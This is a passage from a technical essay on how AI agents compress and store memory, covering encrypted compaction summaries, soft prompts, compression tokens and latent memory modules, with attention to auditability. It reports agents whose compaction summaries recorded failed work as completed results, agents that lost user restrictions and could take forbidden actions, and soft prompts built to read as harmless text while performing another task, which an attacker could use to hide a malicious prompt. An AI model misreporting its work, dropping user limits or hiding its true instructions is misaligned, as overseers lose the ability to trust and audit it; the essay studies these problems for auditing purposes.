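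Outsiders can also test what the model remembers. The user who started the forum thread asked about details from the encrypted part and got accurate answers, so the item preserves information, but a model could answer equally well from text or vectors. Some outsiders have concluded that the item is an encrypted plain-text summary, as Daniel Vaughan's *Context Compaction Showdown* (2026) reports, but the account reposted in BestHub's *How Codex CLI Compresses Context* describes its reconstruction as a best guess. This evidence makes text more likely, but only OpenAI can confirm it.

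### Who could audit the item

The uncertainty matters because encryption and representation make memory opaque in different ways. Anyone with the key can undo encryption completely, but if the content is a set of vectors, decrypting it produces numbers that the key-holder can't simply read.

| | Text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Not encrypted** | Anyone who has the item can read it | Anyone with the item and the model can try recovery methods or a verbaliser, without certainty |
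| **Encrypted** | Only the key-holder can read it | Only the key-holder can try those methods |

OpenAI holds the key to its encrypted item, so a customer who wants an audit has to rely on the company or on someone it gives access to. Auditing is harder for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps such a customer's decryption key but not their data. After a session ends, the customer has the item and OpenAI has the key, so both must cooperate in an audit.

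A customer who saved the original transcript can still check what the agent did, but can't read the encrypted summary the agent worked from after compaction. They would need that summary to explain a later mistake. A rule requiring agents to keep memory in words wouldn't help them unless it also covered encryption.

### What a limited memory has to lose

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat every kind of compaction as a problem in rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much accuracy is lost when a message has to fit in a limited number of bits. Here the rate is the size of the memory, and the distortion is the loss of accuracy on whatever the model does next. Suppose the memory holds at most $B$ bits, $Y$ is the correct answer to a later question $Q$, and $\mathcal Y$ is the set of possible answers. The probability $P_e$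 of a wrong answer then satisfies

$$P_e\;\ge\;\frac{H(Y\mid Q)-B-1}{\log_2|\mathcal Y|}$$

where $H(Y\mid Q)$ is the number of bits in the answer for someone who knows the question. If the answer is one of about a million equally likely codes, it contains 20 bits, and a model with a 9-bit memory must get it wrong at least half the time. The formula is the same for text, cached states and learned vectors.

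A summary of 1,000 tokens can hold up to about 17,000 bits, so this limit rarely prevents the model from answering any one question. But the compactor has to choose what to keep before it knows the question, and if the history contains 1,000 such codes, or 20,000 bits, the summary can't include them all. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that not knowing the question adds only the number of bits needed to specify it, which would be 10 bits here. That is far too low, because not knowing the question raises what the compactor needs to keep from 20 bits to 20,000.

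Real summaries also lose information they had room for. Colaco and Lahjouji had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read a long document containing twelve facts and regularly replace its memory with a summary. Afterward, it recalled between 33 and 56 percent of the facts, and it did worst when it compacted most often. A version that archived the full text and retrieved the relevant part for each question recalled about 95 percent. Twelve short facts fit easily in a paragraph, so the loss probably came more from a weak model choosing poorly what to keep than from a limit on how much a summary can hold. The archive also stored the whole document, so the two methods had equal budgets only in how much text the model read.

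An archive did not help in more realistic tests. Salle and colleagues had OpenCode save the full history to a file before each compaction and tell the agent where it was. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research, the archive made little difference to two models' scores and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. Salle and colleagues point out that agents on such benchmarks already keep their work on disk and can recover much of what a summary omits by reading their own files.

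Colaco and Lahjouji also compare text summaries with learned vectors. Vectors achieve much higher compression, but people can't read them, and they usually work with only one model, whereas a text summary works with any. Part of the compression advantage comes from measuring memory in tokens. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes the place of one token in the context window but can hold 65,536 bits, while a text token can hold 17. Measured in bytes, the advantage may be much smaller. Both forms do well on repetitive prose and tend to lose exact details as the memory budget shrinks.

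### Lost rules

Compaction can drop some of the most important details in a session, the user's restrictions. On ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its behaviour and documentation. The task prompt tells it not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had a language model check the summaries for these three rules. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

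Task scores would not reveal this loss. For the two models with million-token windows, scores were about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent that has lost a restriction may take actions the user explicitly forbade, such as disclosing information or skipping a required check. The OpenCode results probably don't apply to OpenAI's design as the older documentation describes it, because that design keeps user messages verbatim and the ProgramBench rules are in a user message. The current guide mentions only that the new window can include items from the old one, without specifying which.

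### Summaries that are false

A readable text summary can still mislead people. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (July 2026) describes a case from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A script was sending queries to an outside service. The first two succeeded and their results appeared on the screen, but a timeout killed the script before it saved anything. The compaction summary recorded both queries as completed, with specific results. A new session, running an older version of the model, accepted the summary, as did the user and Claude in a separate chat. The output file contained eleven failed attempts and no successful ones.

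The summary described in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* presented unsaved output as a confirmed result. The paper uses the word "fabricate", but the values had appeared on the screen. It proposes that the error happened because compaction doesn't connect a command's output with its exit code, the number that would have shown that the script was killed. This is plausible but unproven, because Anthropic has not published enough detail about how Claude Code compacts a session. The evidence for it is one incident reported by one user. Three other incidents in the paper involve an agent trusting whatever was in its context, but none clearly involves a compaction summary.

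Experiments lend some support to the idea that partial output is especially risky. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools and found that agents confidently fabricated in up to 38 percent of runs when tools returned partial data, while outright refusals tended to produce honest reports of failure. These tests did not involve compaction, but those in *CompAct-Bench* (2026) did. In one case, all twelve compacted contexts kept the crucial fact, and the agents succeeded quickly or ran out of attempts depending on how the context presented that fact's status.

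Min and Chen studied false or unfounded entries on a larger scale, in 667 summaries that OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, wrote while GPT-5.6 Luna worked on tasks in simulated apps. A separate model judged whether each entry had a source in the agent's tool output or in the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
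| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

An entry without a source can still be accurate. Min and Chen did not count the original task as a source, so this category could include correct restatements of the user's request. But some restatements changed its meaning. One user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed this as a to-do to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

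Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and another 3 were contradicted by tool output. The agent might have made the same mistakes with its full history, so compaction may not have caused all 29 failures. On a separate set of tasks, the agent failed 15.9 percent of the time without compaction and 23.2 percent with it.

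Their remedy is to delete entries without a source before the agent sees the summary. This raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. This filter might not have caught the killed script, because the script's results had a source in the terminal output. A developer can add such a filter to any system that produces a readable summary, but only OpenAI could apply one to its encrypted item.

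## Soft prompts and learned compression tokens

If OpenAI's encrypted item does not hold text, it may hold compression tokens, which are vectors that a model has learned to use in place of a longer passage. Compression tokens are similar to soft prompts, the input vectors that developers find by training on examples of a task. Neither has to correspond to words. Soft prompts are the simpler case, and researchers have put more effort into translating them into words.

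### How a soft prompt is trained

Prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts a few extra vectors in front of the token embeddings that the model looks up for its input. It trains only the extra vectors, while the model's weights stay frozen. For a task with inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$, training looks for the soft prompt

$$p^*=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log P(y\mid p,x)\big]$$

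At each training step, the software runs the model on the soft prompt followed by an example, and gradient descent adjusts the soft prompt to make the right answer more probable. A developer can train a sentiment classifier this way with only labeled film reviews, without writing an instruction.

A soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B has 81,920 numbers, or 160 KiB at 16 bits each, so an application could easily keep one for every task. The gain in accuracy can be large. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang et al., 2025) tested T5-small, a very small model, on yes/no questions about a passage, and the best soft prompt raised its accuracy from 38 to 62 percent.

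### Why the nearest words mislead

Soft prompts lie in the same space as token embeddings, so one can try to read them by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with it. Patel and colleagues report that this produces gibberish, and that a model given the resulting text instead of the vectors loses all the improvement from the soft prompt.

Sensible output would be no more trustworthy. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, proposed that for any chosen text there is a soft prompt that reads as that text and still does an unrelated task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. To find such prompts, they added a penalty to the usual training loss $\ell(p)$:

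$$\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

$E(t)$ is the embeddings of the chosen text $t$, and $L$ is its length in tokens. $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly training pulls the soft prompt towards the text. The search also started from $E(t)$.

The experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) and five classification datasets. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. The last column gives the overlap, measured as token F1 from 0 to 100, between the chosen text and the words nearest to the soft prompt.

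| Dataset | What the model classifies | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Overlap with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| AGNews | News articles, by topic | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subj | Sentences, subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| TREC | Questions, by type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

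An overlap of 94 usually means that one word differs. A soft prompt that makes the model classify the sentiment of a review can therefore read as an instruction to flip the sentiment. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With four-token prompts, the overlap stayed below 60.

The experiment shows that the nearest words to a soft prompt from an untrusted source are no evidence of what the prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless text. Because they built their prompts to mislead, the experiment does not show how often an ordinary soft prompt reads as a sensible but false instruction.

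One proposed cause is that soft prompts use parts of the input space that training doesn't cover. Patel and colleagues point out that a transformer receives only the embeddings of real tokens during training. In Llama-3.1-8B these are about 128,000 isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the model is never trained directly on the points between them. Its behaviour there may change abruptly, so a vector close to the embedding of "flip" need not act like the word "flip". *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Luke Bailey and others, which found that soft prompts occupy different regions from natural language.

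The other proposed cause is that many different vectors have the same effect. The training loss depends on the soft prompt only through the model's answers, and a task with two possible labels puts few constraints on tens of thousands of numbers. Khashabi and colleagues note that training from different random starting points gives different soft prompts. They describe many local minima, a good number of which work well, including some close to the embeddings of irrelevant text. A mild penalty is then enough to steer training to a solution with the desired reading.

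The dot-product reading also ignores each vector's magnitude. Multiplying a vector by ten multiplies all its dot products by ten, so its nearest token stays the same although the model receives a different input.

### Vectors that stand in for a passage

Unlike a soft prompt, which stores what a model needs for a task, a compression token stores what the model needs from a passage. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main earlier designs, which differ mostly in their training objectives.

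Gist tokens (Mu and colleagues, 2023) come from fine-tuning a model with an attention mask. The model reads a prompt and then the gist tokens, and the mask stops everything later from attending to the prompt, so the model has to answer from the gist tokens. It is trained to answer well under this constraint, and a prompt can shrink up to 26-fold with a minor loss of quality. AutoCompressor (Chevalier and colleagues, 2023) trains a whole model to read a long text in segments and write a few summary vectors after each, which the model uses in place of that segment when it predicts the text that follows. ICAE, the in-context autoencoder of Ge and colleagues, uses one model both to write the vectors, with a small adapter, and to read them, in its frozen form. The system is trained first to reproduce and continue the passage and later to perform language tasks, and each vector replaces about four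 tokens.

Lossless methods of this kind rarely achieve more than tenfold compression. To find out whether this limit comes from the vectors or from the models that produce them, Kuratov and colleagues trained one vector from scratch for each text, without a compressor model. The method is the same as in prompt tuning, except that the text is the entire training set. The frozen model reads the vector and then the text, and training adjusts the vector to make each next token more probable.

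The table shows the longest text for which the model predicted 99 percent of the tokens correctly, and how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, in bits.

| Text | Llama-3.2-1B, longest text | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B, longest text | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 512 tokens | 2,120 | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction from after October 2024 | 512 tokens | 2,214 | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 |
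| Random words | 316 tokens | 2,265 | 792 tokens | 4,541 |

The fan fiction is newer than the models, so memorisation of books does not explain the result. For a given model, the number of tokens a vector can store depends on the kind of text, but the number of bits hardly does, because the model can predict some words and the vector has to supply only the rest. The best result uses only about 7 percent of the 65,536 bits that a vector of this size can hold. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B could store 7,168 tokens in 16 of them.

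Kuratov and colleagues call this compression lossless, which slightly overstates the result. In their accuracy test, the model predicted each token from the true preceding text, and about 15 of 1,568 tokens could still be wrong. Someone with only the vector would have to let the model continue from its own output, where an early mistake can cause later ones.

### Training to reproduce the text and training to use it

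Vectors of this kind pass the recovery test by design. If $t$ is the text and $z$ the stored vector, training minimises

$$-\log P(t\mid z)$$

which is small only if the reader model, given $z$, goes on to produce $t$. Anyone who has the vector and the model can recover the text by running the model.

A task objective gives no such assurance. Suppose training instead makes the model answer a set of questions $q$ as it would with the text in front of it, by minimising

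$$\sum_q D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid t,q)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid z,q)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. If the text is a personnel file and all the questions concern salaries, a vector that has dropped the home addresses does just as well as one that has kept them. The addresses may survive anyway, but nothing in the training requires it.

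In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) tried both objectives on the same kind of store. A Cartridge is a KV cache of a chosen length whose keys and values are trained by gradient descent on a corpus while the model's weights stay frozen. When they trained one to predict the corpus, it memorised a set of financial documents almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache. But the model then did badly on most other questions about the documents, such as those requiring reasoning or synthesis.

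Their alternative, Self-Study, has three steps:

1. The software cuts the corpus into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens and shows one to the model.
2. The model asks itself a question about the chunk and answers it. One of five generic kinds of instruction, such as "summarisation" or "creative", sets the direction.
3. Training adjusts the Cartridge until the model, without seeing the chunk, gives each token of this conversation nearly the same probability as the model that can see it.

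Cartridges produced answers as good as those produced with the full text in the context window, while using 38.6 times less memory on average. One covered a 484,000-token grammar textbook, which would not fit in the model's 128,000-token window. Training a Cartridge takes about 30 minutes on eight high-end GPUs, so it is worthwhile only if many people ask about the same corpus.

It is uncertain how much of the corpus's wording a Self-Study Cartridge retains. It has enough room, since the textbook's tokens take up about 1 MB and a Cartridge the size of 128 cached tokens takes up 16 MiB in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The self-generated conversations probably repeat much of the text, but passages that no question touched may not be retained. Matching entries against candidate tokens, as with an ordinary cache, is unlikely to work. A Cartridge starts as the real cache of the corpus's opening, which gave better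 results than starting from random numbers, but training then changes nearly every entry.

A stored corpus can also affect how the model handles unrelated subjects, so an accurate description of the contents would not be enough to predict behaviour. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Accuracy fell from 54.7 to 54.3 percent as Cartridges grew from 0.15 to 0.96 GB, but from 54.7 to 45.3 percent when an adapter of similar size stored the corpus instead.

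*CoRoVA* (Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues, 2026) is a second system in which training only on the task discarded information. It compresses each retrieved code snippet into one vector, so a code-completion model can use ten snippets in the space of ten tokens. A small network converts an ordinary embedding of the snippet into a vector that the model can read. When training rewarded only the prediction of the missing code, the vectors for different snippets often pointed in almost the same direction, although the original embeddings had been well separated. Completions matched the real code 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent when the model had no snippets. Also rewarding complete correct lines and penalising the loss of differences between snippets raised the match rate to 47.7 percent.

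### Attempts to put soft prompts into words

No text exists to recover from a soft prompt, but a description might still be possible. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model describe its own soft prompts, using a method called InSPEcT:

1. They run the model on the soft prompt and save its hidden states at one layer.
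2. They write a second prompt that lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. While the model processes this second prompt, they overwrite the placeholders' hidden states at some layer with the saved ones.
4. The model continues the list, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task.

Ramati and colleagues tested this method on the datasets that Khashabi and colleagues had used, with two Llama chat models and soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors. The best descriptions named every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 for word overlap with a reference description, where 1 is perfect. Descriptions were often unclear early in training and improved as the soft prompts got longer and more accurate. They left TREC out of the results because both accuracy and readability were poor. An auditor who got an unintelligible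 description would therefore not know whether the soft prompt had learned nothing or had learned something the method could not express.

Ramati and colleagues' most useful experiment for an auditor used SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in the dataset happen to correlate with certain answers, and a model can exploit this instead of reasoning. When the researchers asked which features the soft prompt used, the resulting descriptions contained such words more often than those from an untrained soft prompt. When a description contained one of these words, the model also gave the associated answer too often. This is evidence of how a soft prompt works, not just which task it performs, but they were checking for words that earlier work had already identified.

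Another option is to train prompts to be readable. Patel and colleagues required that the words nearest to the prompt vectors do what the vectors do, and that people be able to understand those words. To meet the first requirement, they searched directly over real tokens. For the second, they rewarded low perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text high probability. Without this reward, five-word prompts for classifying film reviews with DistilGPT2, a very small model, reached 81 percent accuracy, and the sample they print is "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". With a mild reward, accuracy was 71 percent and the sample is "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely".

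The paper concludes that interpretability and performance fundamentally trade off against each other, but the evidence for this is thin. Accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance, in the most extreme setting, but that setting gave no reward for accuracy. The other results come from tiny models. The examples are better evidence that perplexity did not capture what makes a prompt understandable, since the second prompt has no more to do with film reviews than the first.

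Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator that turns a soft prompt into a description. The translator is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the soft prompts were made for, with a small trained adapter. To get enough soft prompts with known descriptions, they trained one for each of thousands of tasks. One collection had 5,500 classification tasks, each with five related labels, such as drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar. Another had 539 tasks of more varied kinds, such as summarising or writing questions, with ten paraphrases of each instruction. They trained a separate translator on each collection and tested it on tasks held back from training.

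| Test | InSPEcT | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Classification tasks: share of correct labels named | 0% | 80% |
| Varied tasks: word overlap with the real instruction (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.238 |
| Varied tasks: performance with the description as prompt, relative to the soft prompt | 13% | 32% |
| Varied tasks: descriptions that did at least as well as a generic prompt | 47% | 84% |

The 32 percent figure understates the quality of the translations. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 on word overlap with the correct outputs and the translations scored 0.22, but on the training tasks the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2. A quarter of the translations did at least as well as the real instruction. So the translator's mistakes explain only part of the gap. Even a correct statement of the task leaves out most of what a soft prompt adds to performance. Some of what it leaves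 out may just be the exact format of the expected answers.

The score also somewhat overstates the translator's ability. For each task, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten descriptions and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples, which an auditor who found an unlabelled soft prompt could not do. InSPEcT has a similar weakness. In their tests, it produced nothing useful until they had searched 1,024 pairs of layers, scoring the results against known descriptions.

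On seven datasets from outside its training collection, the general translator named 78 percent of the labels on average. Some of its descriptions were fluent but wrong, and their wording gives no sign of the error. It described SST-5, a set of film reviews graded on a five-point scale, as a task of sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For TREC it gave three of the six types of answer, and it described a task about whether one sentence could explain another as one about plot holes. The specialised classification translator found all five SST-5 labels but also listed several that do not exist.

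The more basic limitation comes from the training data. Kongsomjit and colleagues had no way to know what each soft prompt contained, so they used the task's instruction as the correct answer. As they acknowledge, the translator learns to state what the task is, not how the soft prompt solves it. If two soft prompts did the same task and one relied on a shortcut like those in SNLI, the translator would be trained to give both the same description. They suggest building tasks from known sub-tasks, so that the description could list the steps. Wayward prompts would also make a good test of any such translator, including general-purpose verbalisers, because they are built so that their nearest words don't match the task they perform.

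### How a vector's position relates to its content

When vectors are trained one text at a time, similar texts do not seem to produce reliably similar vectors, so an auditor may be unable to learn about an unknown vector from its neighbours. Cherniuk and colleagues made such vectors using Kuratov and colleagues' method, then tried to train a network to produce them directly. The network could only memorise a small set of examples. They found that two compressions of the same text could lie far apart, and that a small change to a vector often made the model reconstruct a completely different text. They do not give figures, so it is unclear how small the changes were, but the result fits the explanation that many vectors have the same effect.

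To delete every copy of a document, an operator of such a store could not rely on searching for similar vectors, and rounding the numbers to save space might replace one text with another. The operator also could not check for a suspected text by compressing it again and comparing the results, as one can with embeddings. The operator could still run the reader model on a stored vector to see what it reconstructs.

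Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, found a much more orderly arrangement with a different way of writing the vector. They run a prompt through the model, take the hidden state $h_i$ of each token at a middle layer, and add these up with weights that a small network predicts from each one:

$$v=\sum_i w_i h_i$$

In a second run, the model receives a placeholder token instead of the prompt, and the software overwrites its hidden state at an early layer with $v$. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on simple lookup tasks, such as naming a country's capital, was 85.4 percent with the vector, 86.9 percent with the full prompt, and 34.0 percent with neither. On three kinds of task that the weighting network had not seen in training, accuracy was 63.0 percent with the vector and 95.0 percent with the full prompt.

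The vector lies close to the hidden states of the prompt's key words. Ardoin and colleagues had a language model reword the question "What is the industry this company operates in?" in 100 ways. The largest weight fell on "industry", "field" or "sector" in 85 percent of the versions, and on the final punctuation mark in most of the others. The informative result is that training put the largest weights on sensible words, not that the vector lies near them, since a weighted sum always lies near the terms with the largest weights. Someone who had only the vector might identify those words by comparing it with the hidden states of likely candidates.

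The two findings are compatible because the vectors come from different procedures. Gradient descent starts over for each text and can reach any of many solutions, whereas a weighted sum gives similar vectors for prompts with similar hidden states. A vector found by gradient descent can also store up to 1,568 tokens almost word for word, while a weighted-sum vector holds the meaning of a short instruction. The weighted sum is more readable and also performed better than a small transformer that could output any vector. The transformer reached only 70.6 percent on the lookup tasks, apparently because it had overfitted its training prompts.

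### What compression tends to lose

Compression tokens lose some kinds of information more than others. *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2025) examines the most effective earlier form of gist compression, which splits a long text into chunks and inserts one gist token after every few ordinary tokens. The model can attend to all the tokens in the chunk it is reading, but only to the gist tokens of earlier chunks.

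They found that tokens paid little attention to anything outside their own chunk, even in tests where the answer was elsewhere. Prediction errors were also higher for tokens at the start of each chunk, while tokens near the end did about as well as in an uncompressed model. They attribute this to a shortcut in training. Only the first few tokens in a chunk depend heavily on the gist tokens, and later ones can rely on their uncompressed neighbours, so the model has little reason to learn to store and use distant details.

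Their remedy, UniGist, trains on the whole sequence at once and gives every token the same narrow window of uncompressed neighbours. The table compares it with two chunk-based methods. All three use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and UniGist uses one gist token per four ordinary tokens. Higher scores are better.

| Task | No compression | AutoCompressor | Activation Beacon | UniGist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
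| Finding planted facts | 99.3 | 23.2 | 61.8 | 91.3 |
| Reranking documents | 55.1 | 20.9 | 34.4 | 45.5 |
| Learning from many examples | 81.8 | 40.1 | 79.2 | 85.8 |
| Summarising | 28.9 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| Average of six task types | 63.9 | 33.6 | 51.8 | 60.4 |

Activation Beacon kept nearly all of the model's ability to learn from examples, which depends on the general pattern, but lost more than a third of its ability to find one planted fact. UniGist's large improvement on planted facts suggests that much of this loss came from training, not from the vectors' capacity. Deng and colleagues designed UniGist, so tests by other teams would be useful.

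The choice of test can hide such losses. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024), a study of gist compression, separates tasks that depend only weakly on the context, such as school maths and common-sense questions, from tasks that need long documents. A model could do well on the first kind even if its memory kept very little of the context.

When a text is too long to fit in one vector, surprising facts such as account numbers and unusual names are probably the first to be lost. Kuratov and colleagues found that these longer texts got about the same reduction in uncertainty as shorter ones, roughly 4,900 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. The model has to guess the rest, and it can easily guess common phrases but not an account number. This is an inference from the capacity figures and needs a direct test. If it is right, a passage recovered from an overfull vector would read smoothly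 but contain wrong names or numbers.

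## Latent memory modules for agents

A latent memory module turns an agent's past experience into vectors, selects some of them for the current step, and feeds them to the reader model in place of text. A compression token, by contrast, represents a passage that has already been selected. An agent that has worked through hundreds of tasks needs the selection step because its full record is too long for the reader model and most of it is irrelevant to the next step.

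### Where the vectors come from

The survey by Hu and colleagues groups latent memories by origin. Generated memories are new vectors that an auxiliary model or trained component writes after reading an agent's experience. Reused memories are states that the reader model has already computed, most often its KV cache. Transformed memories are existing states that the system has pruned or merged to make them smaller.

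MemGen, which Guibin Zhang, Muxin Fu and Shuicheng Yan introduced in 2025, generates memory while the reader model is reasoning. A trained trigger decides when to pause, a component called the weaver writes a few vectors, and the reader model continues with them in its context. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashMem* that the weaver has to process the history again because it has its own weights and can't use the reader model's cache.

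FlashMem generates vectors too, but from the cache that the reader model already has:

1. At each token, the software measures how widely the last layer spreads its attention over the context. The measure is entropy, $-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$ for attention shares $a_j$, averaged over the attention heads.
2. If the entropy is in the top 15 percent of values seen on sample data, generation pauses.
3. A one-layer network starts from the model's latest hidden state, attends to the existing cache and writes eight vectors.
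4. The software runs these vectors through the model, adds their keys and values to the cache, and lets generation resume.

With 64,000 tokens of context, average latency was 12.3 milliseconds for FlashMem, 62.0 for MemGen and 10.0 for the plain model. The fivefold speed-up that Hou and colleagues report is therefore relative to MemGen, and FlashMem is slower than the plain model. FlashMem also doesn't shorten the context, because it adds its eight vectors to the existing cache.

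These vectors may also hold little memory of past experience. Hou and colleagues trained the small network on correct worked solutions written by stronger proprietary models, so that its vectors would make those solutions more probable. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the module raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 65.1 to 70.1 percent. Each problem is only a few sentences long, so there is almost no past experience to recall, and the model can still attend to the whole problem. The vectors probably carry problem-solving help that the network learned in training, so recovering only the text they came from would not explain most of their effect.

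### ElasticMem, from stored experience to inserted vectors

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, built a module that reuses and then transforms. It works on chunks of past experience, such as a stretch of dialogue or a written plan from an earlier task:

1. **Storing.** A frozen copy of the base model reads each chunk once. The memory bank keeps the chunk's text, the hidden state of its last token as a search key, and the hidden states of its last 20 tokens as content.
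2. **Searching.** Given a question, the reader model picks one extra token from its ordinary vocabulary. The software runs the model on the question and that token, and compares the resulting hidden state with the search keys by cosine similarity.
3. **Allotting.** A small transformer looks at all the retrieved chunks together and gives each one a budget $b_j$ between 0 and 20 vectors. A budget of 0 drops the chunk.
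4. **Inserting.** The system takes the last $b_j$ content states of each chunk, passes them through a trained projector, and places the results in the reader model's input between the question and the answer options.

The budgets come from trial and error. For each training question, the system samples several complete attempts, each with its own extra token, budgets and answer, and scores attempt $g$ with a reward $r_g$ of 1 or 0. It then computes

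$$A_g=\frac{r_g-\text{mean}(r)}{\max(\text{std}(r),\sigma_{\min})}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of four attempts are right, they get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training makes the choices in the first pair more probable and those in the second pair less so. It adjusts the projector, the budget network and an adapter on the reader model, while the bank stays frozen.

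In one example, the question is how meditation helped someone study. The search ranked memories about group projects and peer study near the top, but the budget network gave them little of the budget. It gave more to lower-ranked memories that connected meditation with less stress, and anxiety with poorer thinking. Feng and colleagues note that such cases don't establish that any one memory caused a success.

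ElasticMem is only partly auditable. The bank stores the source text, so there is no need to recover it, and anyone can log which chunks the search returned and how many vectors each one got. But the extra token's meaning is no guide to the search, because training selects the token for the hidden state it produces. It is also unclear how much of a chunk the reader model receives. For a 300-token chunk, the bank keeps 20 of the 300 hidden states. Those 20 can carry information about earlier tokens, but the frozen encoder is not trained to put it there in a form the reader model can use. The reward depends only on right answers, so training does not favour vectors that can be put into words.

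### A latent memory that decodes to text

In *NextMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a memory for facts. Because such a memory must preserve details, they trained its vectors so that a decoder could reconstruct the original text from them. The encoder and decoder are the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different adapters.

The encoder reads the text $s$ followed by a marker and takes the last hidden state as the first vector, $h^1$. It appends $h^1$ to its own input, runs again to get $h^2$, and continues until it has 15 vectors. Training then has two stages. The decoder first learns to copy, by reading a text and a marker and writing the text again. After that the decoder stays frozen, and training replaces the text it sees with vectors, one block at a time. At step $k$, the first $k$ blocks of text give way to $k$ vectors, and the encoder learns to minimise

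$$-\log P\big(\text{first } k \text{ blocks}\mid h^1,\dots,h^k,\ \text{remaining text}\big)$$

The gradual replacement matters. Without it, word overlap between the decoded and original text on one dataset fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

The table gives the overlap (F1, where 1 is perfect) and the share of questions that a model answered correctly from three versions of the same passages. The questions in HotpotQA and SQuAD are about Wikipedia passages, and those in LoCoMo and LongMemEval are about long conversations.

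| Dataset | Overlap after decoding | Answers from the vectors | Answers from the decoded text | Answers from the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.982 | 51.8% | 80.7% | 93.5% |
| SQuAD | 0.892 | 32.2% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| LoCoMo | 0.961 | 28.7% | 54.1% | 69.9% |
| LongMemEval | 0.944 | 19.7% | 54.0% | 69.7% |

The older ICAE reached overlaps of only 0.70 to 0.79 on these datasets although it used 128 vectors, and DyPRAG, which writes each passage into adapter weights, reproduced almost nothing. But the original text scored 13 to 18 points higher than the decoded text on every dataset. The gap was 13 points even on HotpotQA, where the decoding looks nearly perfect. Perhaps the few words that change are often the ones a question asks about. The two tests may also have used texts of different lengths, since Zhang and colleagues sampled sentences for the overlap test.

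The vectors save space in the context window but take up more disk space than text. Fifteen vectors of 4,096 numbers take about 34 KiB even after NextMem rounds them to 4 bits, roughly 60 times what 128 tokens of plain English text need. The vectors can also serve as a search index, which would remove the need for separate embeddings, but NextMem found a correct LoCoMo passage in its top five for only 44 percent of queries, compared with 80 percent for a standard embedding model.

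Whether such a memory is still opaque depends on how the agent uses it. If the system decodes the vectors into words before passing them to the reader model, a log can record exactly what the model received. The memory then stores text in an unusual format, with errors that the decoder doesn't flag. The system also loses some of the context savings, because the decoded text is full length.

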